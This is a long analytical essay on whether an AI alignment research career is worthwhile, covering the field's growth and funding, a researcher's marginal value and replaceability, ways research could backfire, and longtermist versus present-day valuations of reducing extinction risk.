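Policy can also make developers use research they would otherwise ignore. A company that accepts an alignment tax voluntarily falls behind its rivals. If a law imposes the tax on every company, none of them falls behind a domestic rival. Amodei's principles would let the authorities stop companies from training or deploying a model that doesn't meet safety standards suited to its abilities. But officials can enforce such a standard only if researchers know how to test whether a model meets it, and companies can meet it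 while continuing to train and deploy models only if researchers have found a method that works.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it will be difficult to make one as rigorous for AI. A law requiring safety cases today might therefore produce a lot of paperwork or stop training altogether, depending on how strictly officials applied it.

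Shlegeris's prices can show how research and policy work combine. Suppose an aligned system costs ten times as much as an unaligned one, so it takes 3.3 years longer to afford, and the most careful developer is three months ahead. Researchers then cut the price to double that of an unaligned system, which reduces the wait to one year. The developer's lead is still too short, but a law that holds its rivals back for another nine months would give it the year it needs. Without the research, the same law would leave it more than two years short.

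In this example, a little more of either kind of work may achieve nothing until the other is far enough along. If researchers had cut the tax to 15%, the developer could absorb it within its three-month lead, and the law would add little. If they could not expect to get it below ten times, only a delay of more than three years would help. A newcomer choosing between the two careers therefore has to judge how large the tax is likely to be, as well as which work she would be better at.

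## How much does one more researcher add?

Alignment research can be valuable even if one more alignment researcher isn't, because other people may do the work without her. A newcomer needs to estimate her marginal value, which is the difference she would make given everyone already in the field. Early supporters of the career could point out that hardly anyone was working on the problem, but that is less true every year.

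### A larger and much richer field

In 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and about 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 the technical group had grown to roughly 620 and the non-technical group to roughly 490. The technical figure covers evaluation and security as well as alignment, and includes 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR.

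These numbers are rough. They cover only organisations known for AI safety work, include just 40 technical staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, and leave out many Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the count. Other errors inflate the totals. Apart Research appears twice, and a Cambridge centre contributes 25 people to the non-technical total, although perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns advanced AI.

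The number of published papers suggests a much larger field. In 2019, nine of the papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences were about AI safety, or 0.3% of the total. In 2026 there were 999 at the first two conferences alone, or 8.3%. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder. Many of the other authors probably work on safety part-time. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so some may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Even so, a newcomer may be joining a field of several thousand people rather than 600.

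Funding has grown even faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

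Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't yet published a list of its AI safety grants. But it leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams.

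Work on making AI more capable still gets far more investment than alignment, about 100 times as much by Dickens's estimate. That ratio matters for whether safety research can keep up, but how much one more researcher would add depends more on how many people already work on safety. Even a field much smaller than capabilities research can have enough people to do the most obvious projects.

### Seven in a million

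If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours assumes, and n is the number of researchers, then:

progress = k × ln(n) + a constant

The number k measures how much the field gains from growing. Doubling the field adds k × ln(2), or about 0.69k, and adding one person to a field of n people adds about k/n.

Suppose that doubling a field of 1,000 researchers would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. Then k is 0.005/0.693, or 0.0072, and one more researcher cuts the risk by 0.0072/1,000, or about 7 in a million. The 0.5 points are invented, and the calculation assumes that the new researcher is as good as the average one and stays in the field as long.

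With the same k, her contribution depends on the size of the field.

| Researchers in the field | Risk removed by one more |
|---|---|
| 300 | 24 in a million |
| 600 | 12 in a million |
| 1,000 | 7.2 in a million |
| 2,000 | 3.6 in a million |
| 5,000 | 1.4 in a million |

The number of technical researchers has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, which implies around 240 in 2020, when Shlegeris gave his talk. If there are now 1,000, a newcomer adds about a quarter of what she would have added then. Someone who thought in 2020 that alignment research was ten times as good as her next-best career could still choose it today, because it would be about 2.5 times as good. Someone who thought it was twice as good should have changed her mind, unless she thinks the stakes have risen. They may have, since Carlsmith's estimate of the risk roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022. If k doubled, she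 would add half of what she would have added in 2020, rather than a quarter.

She should also use the size of the field during her career, which may be much larger than when she applies. If this year's money eventually triples the number of researchers to 3,000, her contribution falls to 2.4 in a million. But funding can grow faster than the supply of experienced researchers, and Coefficient Giving is also encouraging the organisations it funds to spend more on computing power and salaries.

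### Why a logarithm?

Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the argument for problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing a concrete description of human values. Suppose a problem will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and someone has no idea where in that range it falls. She might give equal chances to 100–1,000, 1,000–10,000 and 10,000–100,000. If she also spreads her uncertainty evenly within each range on a logarithmic scale, then every doubling of effort has the same 10% chance of solving the problem, whether from 200 researcher-years to 400 or from 20,000 to 40,000.

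Cotton-Barratt made a similar claim about whole research fields, which contain many separate problems. Earlier researchers solve the easier problems, so further progress takes more and more effort. He expected this to hold only "over a reasonable range" of resources.

When people use the framework of scale, tractability and neglectedness to make predictions, they rely on a similar assumption. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the framework implies logarithmic progress only if scale and tractability stay constant as resources grow.

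The logarithm is a starting point for people who know very little about a problem, and anyone who knows more should use that knowledge. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Spending $2 million instead of $1 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people, but doubling $100 billion would have made a real difference.

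The Global Priorities Project, a research group, considered a task that combines a problem of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. The task takes at least 1,000 units of work to finish, so early effort may seem to achieve nothing while later effort achieves a lot. Parts of AI safety are like this. If a company needs 50 people to check its agents' activity properly, hiring the fiftieth could matter more than hiring the tenth.

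Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers the case where some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others and researchers can tell roughly which ones. They will pursue the best first, and the rest can add only a limited amount. Progress may look logarithmic for a long time before it levels off. In that case, k/n overestimates what people who join late will add, unless they find a good line of inquiry that others missed.

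Some areas of alignment still have few researchers. Of 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Only 34 were on scheming and deception, and nine were on control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. A lot of safety research isn't published at conferences, so the true gap may be smaller. A newcomer to a small area may still add more than the size of the whole field suggests, unless the area is small because it is unpromising.

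### Who would have taken the job?

Cotton-Barratt emphasises that the value of extra work depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an organisation hires a newcomer of average ability instead of someone 80% as good. If the other candidate leaves the field, the newcomer adds only a fifth of a researcher, or 1.4 in a million in the earlier example. If the other candidate takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains a whole researcher.

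One more researcher mostly adds to the total if the field has too few good candidates, but if it has too few jobs, she mostly takes one that someone else would have had.

The amount of money available suggests that a lack of jobs is not the main limit on the field's growth. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, adding 1,000 researchers to a field of 1,000 for five years would cost $1.5 billion, less than funders expect to give in 2026 alone. If money were enough to produce good researchers, funders could already have doubled the field. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

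However, Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it said so, and a shortage of people doesn't always produce vacancies. In September it also said that its own work was limited mainly by staff time, but five weeks later its careers page listed no open roles, according to Manifund. Money is also harder to get for small projects than you would expect from the totals. One Manifund programme had $1 million to give in 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the programme funded only 33.

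Training programmes attract far more applicants than they accept. MATS, one of the best-known research fellowships, pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer of 2026, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. The rate was 6.4% for applicants interested in experimental research and 2.2% for those interested in computing infrastructure. In the summer of 2022, MATS accepted 33% of applicants. Many other fellowships now accept fewer than 3%.

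MATS mentors also ranked 63 people who ended up on the waiting list. If one of the 126 had turned down her place, MATS could probably have given it to someone a mentor had already judged good enough. A fellow who barely gets in is therefore probably quite replaceable there. But many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so an outstanding applicant may not be taking a place from anyone.

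A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that fellows are getting better. One employer in the field believes that typical MATS fellows have become worse, saying that the programme increasingly selects for machine learning skill and that many fellows can't explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS staff disagree, citing better mentor ratings and higher scores on coding tests. The disagreement is partly about what kind of researcher the field lacks.

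Fellowships also help some people mainly by giving them an advantage over other job applicants. When MATS (2026) asked former fellows how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a better résumé or reference can help an employer find the right person but may only change who gets the job. The survey is poor evidence about careers because former fellows chose whether to answer. Its summary also gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, while its table gives 83–100%.

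### The shortage of experienced people

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than the total number of full-time staff in the field a year earlier. Not all of them will get jobs in the field. Organisations say they are short of people who can do useful research without much supervision, and of people who can supervise others.

At first, a beginner can reduce the total amount of research that gets done. If a senior researcher is ten times as productive as she is and spends an eighth of his time helping her, he loses 1.25 times as much output as she produces. Helping her is still worthwhile if she improves quickly and works for long enough afterwards, but much less so if transformative AI arrives in two years.

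Someone who can supervise other researchers may add more than someone who does excellent research alone. If a research manager allows an organisation to hire five good beginners whom nobody else could have supported, most of their work counts as her contribution. Research managers don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves. There may be more potential mentors than organisations suggest, since MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme.

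Some of the scarcest staff don't do research. In the spring of 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide decided how to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year among AI safety projects. Organisations also struggled to hire senior operations staff who understood the field. Some of these openings drew hundreds of applicants, but employers rejected nearly all of them. A newcomer who is an ordinary researcher but an unusually good organiser might do more for alignment by running an organisation that employs researchers than by doing research.

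### Fit and Shlegeris's own choice

Shlegeris once had to choose between working for MIRI and working for Christiano. MIRI wanted people good at functional programming and type theory, which suited him, while Christiano wanted someone good at machine learning, which did not. He asked Christiano how much worse his work would be if he went to MIRI, and Christiano said four times worse.

He chose MIRI anyway, partly because of this comparative advantage. He also thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano were all much smarter than he was, and two of the three worked at MIRI.

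Some invented numbers show when his choice would make sense. Suppose his work for Christiano is worth 1 whoever is right about alignment, and his work at MIRI is worth 0.25 if Christiano is right. If Shlegeris gives MIRI's view a two-thirds chance, MIRI is the better choice if his work there would be worth at least about 1.4 in the case where MIRI is right. But Yudkowsky and Soares were colleagues with similar views, so counting them as two independent opinions exaggerates the support for MIRI. If he gives the two views even odds, his work at MIRI would have to be worth at least 1.75 in that case.

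By 2020 Shlegeris had moved towards Christiano's view in many ways, but he stayed at MIRI because of his comparative advantage. He gave only a 50% chance that his research was the good kind. MIRI has since acknowledged that its main research initiative largely failed, which is some evidence that Christiano was right. Shlegeris could not have known that when he chose, and he might have been much less productive in a job that didn't suit him. When he compares possible projects, he counts one he really enjoys as two or three times as valuable.

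Fit can change the result more than the size of the field does. In the invented example, an average researcher who displaces someone 80% as good removes 1.4 in a million of the risk. Someone three times as productive as average, in a job that would have stayed empty, removes about 22 in a million. A student usually can't tell which of these she will be. She can learn more by spending a few months on a small research project than by refining her estimate of k.

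### Counting research instead of risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to quantify some of these corrections. It published models that estimated how much research student programmes, competitions and conference events would each produce for their cost. It measured research in "quality-adjusted research years", which give more weight to work by more capable researchers and to work on more relevant topics.

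Models like these can help a funder choose between two training programmes. They can't show whether either is a good use of money compared with malaria nets, because they estimate the amount of research but not how much a year of it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured that reduction, which is k in the earlier example. The models were also built before AI agents could do much research. An agent that runs experiments for $4 an hour makes some of the research years the models counted far less valuable.

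### Can an extra researcher do harm?

The calculation so far assumes that her work makes AI at least slightly safer. Her work could instead make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development, making people too confident in unsafe systems, or strengthening a company that is racing to build superintelligence.

Even a small speed-up would matter. By the previous section's arithmetic, a researcher in a field of 1,000 cancels out a year of her own work if that work brings dangerous AI forward by about nine hours. If Christiano's work at OpenAI brought it forward by three days, in line with his own guess of a few days, a field of 1,000 lost about eight researcher-years. His work on RLHF could easily have been worth more than eight years of an average researcher's time, but most researchers have less influence than he does, both on alignment and on how soon dangerous AI arrives.

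People often reply that companies would have made the same discovery soon anyway. That may well be true, especially of methods that improve a product, but it reduces the benefits as well as the harm. If another team would have published the same method three months later, the original researcher is responsible for only three months of the extra safety and of the faster progress.

Correct research can still do harm if it gives false reassurance. Suppose a company's new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the company's restrictions on its use prevent half of the possible disasters, leaving a 5% risk. A researcher then invents a test that catches 40% of dangerous systems. If the company lifts its restrictions on any system that passes, the risk rises to 6%. If it keeps the restrictions, the risk falls to 3%. The researcher therefore has to consider how the company will use the test.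 She can reduce the danger by publishing how often the test fails, though readers may overlook that figure.

The worry about racing companies applies to many newcomers, because these companies employ many alignment researchers and pay them well. A respected safety team can help a company attract staff and reassure politicians. Some critics also complain that programmes set up to reduce the risk end up supplying skilled engineers to the companies causing it. People who take these jobs reply that they can study the newest models and influence how the company uses them, and that if every cautious person refused, the company would hire less cautious ones. This argument is stronger for someone working on safeguards the company might otherwise neglect than for someone whose work mostly makes its products more attractive. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of these companies could do more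 good by starting their own projects.

Even a large chance of harm doesn't necessarily make the career a bad choice. Suppose her work has a 70% chance of reducing the risk by 7.2 in a million and a 30% chance of increasing it by the same amount. On average, she reduces it by about 2.9 in a million. If the harm is twice as large as the benefit, the average reduction falls to about 0.7 in a million, and if it is three times as large, she increases the risk on average. Researchers disagree about which work is harmful, so a newcomer can't avoid the problem by following her employer's advice.

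## Does the case depend on valuing the distant future?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, begins *High risk, low reward* with two wars that Derek Parfit imagined in 1984. The first kills 99% of the world's people and the second kills everyone. If only people alive now count, the second war is about 1% worse than the first. Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because it would also prevent the lives of all the survivors' descendants.

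The deaths of 8 billion people would be terrible on almost any moral view, not only on Parfit's, which gives great weight to future generations. Someone who cares only about people alive now could therefore have a strong reason to work on alignment, depending on how far one researcher can lower the risk of extinction.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

Tarsney and Thomas note in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) that recent defences of longtermism all rely in some way on the enormous size of the future. In 2013, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, which comes to 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom called this scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement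 and minds that run on computers.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) quotes this calculation and a later one by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for each life saved, counting future lives.

In the previous section's invented example, one more alignment researcher reduces the risk of catastrophe by 7.2 in a million. If 10^16 lives are at stake, she would save 72 billion of them on average. No ordinary charity could match that, even if the estimate of her effect were thousands of times too high.

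The calculation assumes that creating a person who has 50 happy years is as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone who already exists. Many people reject this because they think it is good to make people happy, but much less important, or not important at all, to create more happy people. They may still have other reasons to care about extinction. According to *Ethics of existential risk*, Ord's *The Precipice* discusses five, which concern the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's significance in the cosmos.

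### Counting only people alive now

Multiplying the same 7.2 in a million by the 8 billion people alive today gives about 58,000 lives saved by one researcher's career, if every other premise holds. The estimate also assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone. Preventing a catastrophe in which people lose control of the world but survive would save fewer lives.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could prevent one death from malaria. At that price, saving 58,000 lives would cost about $290 million. Someone who donated $50,000 a year for 30 years would save about 300 lives.

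Malaria mostly kills young children, so bed nets save more years of life per death prevented. Thorstad estimates that they cost about $100 per year of life saved. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculated that the average person alive has about 32.5 years left, so saving 58,000 lives would save about 1.9 million years of life. Bed nets would save as many years for about $190 million.

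These comparisons depend heavily on the invented figure for how much research lowers the risk. Gregory Lewis used a far lower one. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and supposed that $1 billion would cut one year's risk by a hundredth. That reduction of one in a million would save about 250,000 years of life at roughly $4,000 each. When he used ranges instead of single values, the cost per year of life came to between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

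So Lewis expected $1 billion to achieve about a seventh of one researcher's expected effect in the invented example. The table shows what each assumption implies if the researcher costs $300,000 a year for five years.

| Assumption | Risk removed by $1.5 million of research | Years of life saved | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 7.2 in a million | 1.9 million | $0.80 |
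| As good as bed nets | 0.06 in a million | 15,000 | $100 |
| Lewis's single values | 0.0015 in a million | About 400 | About $4,000 |

Lewis considered his figures conservative by the standards of people who work on existential risk, and they cover extinction from every cause. Carlsmith puts the risk from AI alone at more than 10% by 2070. But a tenfold difference in risk explains only a small part of the nearly 5,000-fold gap. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how much risk a given amount of money can remove.

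Lewis estimated that preventing extinction is a worse use of money than funding the best global health charities but a better one than funding extra healthcare in rich countries. He suspected this was roughly right, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same cause were best on every moral view. But he said people who put the risk higher, or knew of easier ways to reduce it, might reasonably disagree.

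If only people alive today count, the date of a catastrophe also matters. One in 2090 would be much less bad than one in 2030, because many people alive today will have died by then. Short AI timelines therefore strengthen the case for someone with this view. Most people alive today should still be alive in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI.

### What governments pay to save a life

Governments often pay far more than $5,000 to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley applied the American government's usual cost-benefit test to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They started from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these estimates imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within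 ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then considered a package of measures against all three dangers. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
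- The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more, which makes those lives worth at least $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes the test even with these cautious choices. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley thought a reduction of 0.5 points was more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. But they offered no detailed evidence for either reduction, and the package would fail their cautious version of the test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

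This is a good argument for governments to fund alignment research, but a weaker one for choosing it as a career. Most of the money in the package would go towards preventing pandemics, and only up to $10 billion towards AI safety and governance. The package also looks much less cost-effective than bed nets. If it saved at least 5 million people worldwide for $400 billion, it would cost up to $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if it reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The AI spending alone would be as cost-effective as bed nets if its $10 billion cut the decade's risk by 0.04 percentage points.

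Shulman and Thornley also warn against using longtermism to set government policy. If losing future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept huge costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley think policies based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk nearly as much, and that longtermists can try to persuade people to pay for refuges as an extra.

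### If every century is dangerous

Longtermists often believe both that humanity faces a high risk of extinction and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that the first belief weakens the case for the second, because if every century is dangerous, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this one.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Let F be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again:

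F = (1 − r)(v + F)

Solving for F gives v(1 − r)/r, so surviving this century is worth v + F, or v/r. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of survival rises by fr, and the gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out. The table shows this for a cut of one-tenth.

| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Gain |
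|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 100v | 0.1v |
| 20% | 2 points | 5v | 0.1v |

When the risk is 20% rather than 1%, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by 20 times as much, but the future it protects is worth only a twentieth as much. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. If a researcher instead reduces the risk by a fixed amount, such as 7.2 in a million, that reduction is worth a twentieth as much at 20% risk as at 1%.

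Thorstad's model greatly reduces the longtermist figure but does not change the one for people alive now. Suppose the population stays at 8 billion, so a century contains 800 billion years of life. People alive now have about 260 billion years left between them. At 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth 4,000 billion years of life, or about 15 times those remaining years. The ratio is about 300 at 1% risk and nearly 4 million in Bostrom's scenario. Someone who accepts the model and cares about future people should therefore still value her work more than someone who counts only the living does.

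Future centuries may be better or more populous than this one, which raises the gain from reducing risk. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting the risk by one-tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% and 495v when it is 2%. Pessimism about the risk then reduces the value of preventing extinction even more.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, finds that a higher risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in the long term, including in preventing extinction. This may help explain why societies spend so little on prevention.

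### Would the danger pass?

A longtermist can avoid Thorstad's conclusion by denying that the risk stays constant. If it is high now but will soon be very low, surviving the dangerous period gives humanity a long and safe future. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table gives his results for cutting this century's risk by one-tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

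| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

(Thorstad's text gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16v.)

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a lot to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

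Thorstad considers several reasons to expect humanity to be safer later. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it. Settling other planets would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000.

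People who work on alignment usually have a different reason. An aligned superintelligent system might find ways to stop engineered pandemics and prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival system. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage such risks. If so, solving alignment would remove one danger and help with the others, and the perils might end within decades.

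Thorstad set this possibility aside in his paper because it raises too many questions about AI to settle there. But he has argued separately against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI's intelligence will grow ever faster until it is orders of magnitude beyond people's. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained that some defenders now claim only that AI will improve, a much weaker prediction. If he is right about the singularity, AI may create new dangers without becoming powerful enough to end the old ones.

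METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes his position harder to defend, though it doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating for long. An AI system might also make the world much safer without being vastly more intelligent than people. It is harder to say whether anyone would use it that way, because developers could use an aligned system to seize power instead, and a single entity strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also do enormous harm.

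Readers of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version that Thorstad posted online, objected that constant risk is a strange assumption. Even a risk of 0.01% per century leaves almost no chance of surviving 10 billion years, yet engineers regularly make complicated machines far more reliable. Thorstad answered that humanity has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling quickly, and that someone needs to explain why it would.

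Another reader argued that a time of perils shouldn't seem especially unlikely. The risk was evidently low for most of human history, so if it is high now, the main question is whether it will fall again or stay high. Others pointed out that it might also rise steadily or fluctuate. That seems a fair reason for doubt, but a longtermist doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall. If there is a 10% chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, a cut of one-tenth is worth at least 16v, compared with 0.1v in the simple model.

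### How to count the risk

Another of Thorstad's objections, in *Three mistakes*, is that longtermists calculate as if people today could change the total risk over a very long time. If humanity would otherwise be certain to die out within a billion years, reducing that risk by even Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point means bringing the risk per century down to about two in a million and keeping it there. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many longtermists believe in.

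Longtermists may also ignore the dangers that would remain after one risk is reduced. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live on Earth for the next million years. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers only this century's risk, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, far above his benchmark of $100 for global health.

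Correcting for other dangers weakens the case for alignment research less if aligned AI would also reduce those dangers. Otherwise, preventing an AI takeover may only preserve humanity until an engineered pandemic a century later.

Thorstad adds that population forecasts leave a significant chance of far fewer people than the billion in Bostrom's scenario. Computer minds could instead increase the population, so he wants longtermists to model it rather than assume a convenient number. None of these objections affects the figure of 58,000 lives, which counts only people alive today.

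### Should anyone act on tiny probabilities?

If 10^16 lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. A donor who maximises the expected number of lives saved should choose this over saving 9,000 people for certain, even though the cut in risk will almost certainly make no difference. Philosophers call this reasoning "fanaticism", and some argue that a reasonable person may ignore such small probabilities.

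Most estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny, so alignment research isn't an obvious case of fanaticism. Only each researcher's share is small. According to Shulman and Thornley, officials often value safety by asking how much people would pay to lower their risk of dying by about 1 in 10,000. Someone who ignored all probabilities below that level would dismiss one researcher with an effect of 7.2 in a million, but would have to count 14 of them working together, because their combined effect is just over 1 in 10,000. It would be odd if the same work became worthwhile only when the researchers joined a team.

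Expected value alone doesn't show that a cautious person is wrong to prefer saving 300 lives through bed nets over taking a job that has a 99.999% chance of not affecting whether humanity survives.

Errors in the estimate are a greater concern. No current evidence can distinguish an effect of 7 in a million from 7 in a billion. At 7 in a billion, the researcher saves 58 people alive today on average, fewer than the donor's 300. By Bostrom's figures, she still saves 72 million. The longtermist case is therefore much less sensitive to mistakes about her effect, but almost nothing she could learn about her work would change its conclusion. Someone who finds that suspicious has a good reason to look at the present-day figure as well.

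### Survival or a better future

Even people who care most about the distant future may think survival is the wrong thing to work on. In its 2025 series *Better Futures*, Forethought argued that improving the future that survivors would have may matter more than making survival more likely. A civilisation could last for a billion years and still waste most of its opportunities, for example under a permanent dictatorship.

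The 2035 estimates from Forethought's note on timelines show how this could happen. Mia put the average value of a future without AI takeover at 27% of the best possible, and Will at 6.8%. If the risk of takeover is 10% and a future after takeover is worth nothing, removing all of that risk would do as much good as raising Mia's 27% to 30%, or Will's 6.8% to about 7.6%.

Those gains look small, but it is much less clear how anyone would achieve them. An alignment researcher can at least test whether a method makes a model less deceptive, while someone trying to improve people's values a thousand years from now has no comparable test, and her influence may disappear within a generation. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power is a more concrete goal. It also matters to those who care only about people alive today, who would have to live under whoever took control.

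## What do the premises come to when they are combined?

Shlegeris ended his Stanford talk by estimating the probability of each of his five cruxes, assuming the earlier ones were true, and then multiplying the probabilities.

| Crux | Shlegeris's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would be a big deal | 95% | 95% |
| It is plausibly soon, and the next big deal | 60% | 57% |
| Thinking ahead does good | 70% | 40% |
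| Developers will use good solutions | 70% | 28% |
| His own research is the good kind | 50% | 14% |

He felt more than 95% sure of the first crux, but he no longer let himself go above that figure because he had once made a terrible error with a very confident forecast. He noted afterwards that 14% was somewhat lower than one would expect from his enthusiasm for his work.

### What the 14% measures

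The product is the chance that AGI arrives within about 50 years, nothing else transforms the world first, and developers make AI safer using research like Shlegeris's. The chance that he prevents a catastrophe is far smaller, because he is one of many researchers. The product also leaves out how much good his work would do if all three things happened, and how much he could do in another job.

He admitted that his figure for thinking ahead was more naturally a weighting than a probability. If early research is certain to be worth 70% as much as research in the year AGI arrives, his story has a 20% chance of coming true, and his work is worth 70% as much if it does. If there is instead a 70% chance that early research is worth just as much and a 30% chance that it is worth nothing, the story has a 14% chance. The expected value is the same in both cases, but 14% is a probability only in the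 second.

Early work could also be worth only a fifth or a tenth as much as work in the final year, which would lower the product to 4% or 2%. This weighting makes sense only if it multiplies the benefit of a year of research at the end. An estimate of what a year of research does today already includes the discount, so applying the weighting would count it twice.

A career can still be the best choice when the product is low. A rescue team with a 14% chance of saving a crew of 50 saves seven people on average, which is more than a team that is certain to save five. Suppose Shlegeris's research achieves nothing if any crux is false, and his best alternative is certain to work. Research is then the better choice if it would do more than about seven times as much good as the alternative when all five cruxes are true.

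### Can a long list make anything look unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of a series of steps often get an answer that is far too low, a mistake he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". In one of his examples, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination, and Trump got through all of them.

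*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of what goes wrong. When estimating a later stage, forecasters may forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or may assume it without changing their minds enough. Anyone who sees Trump win four stages should conclude that he is a much stronger candidate than they had thought. Forecasters may also miss other routes to the same result. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

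| Odds given to each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
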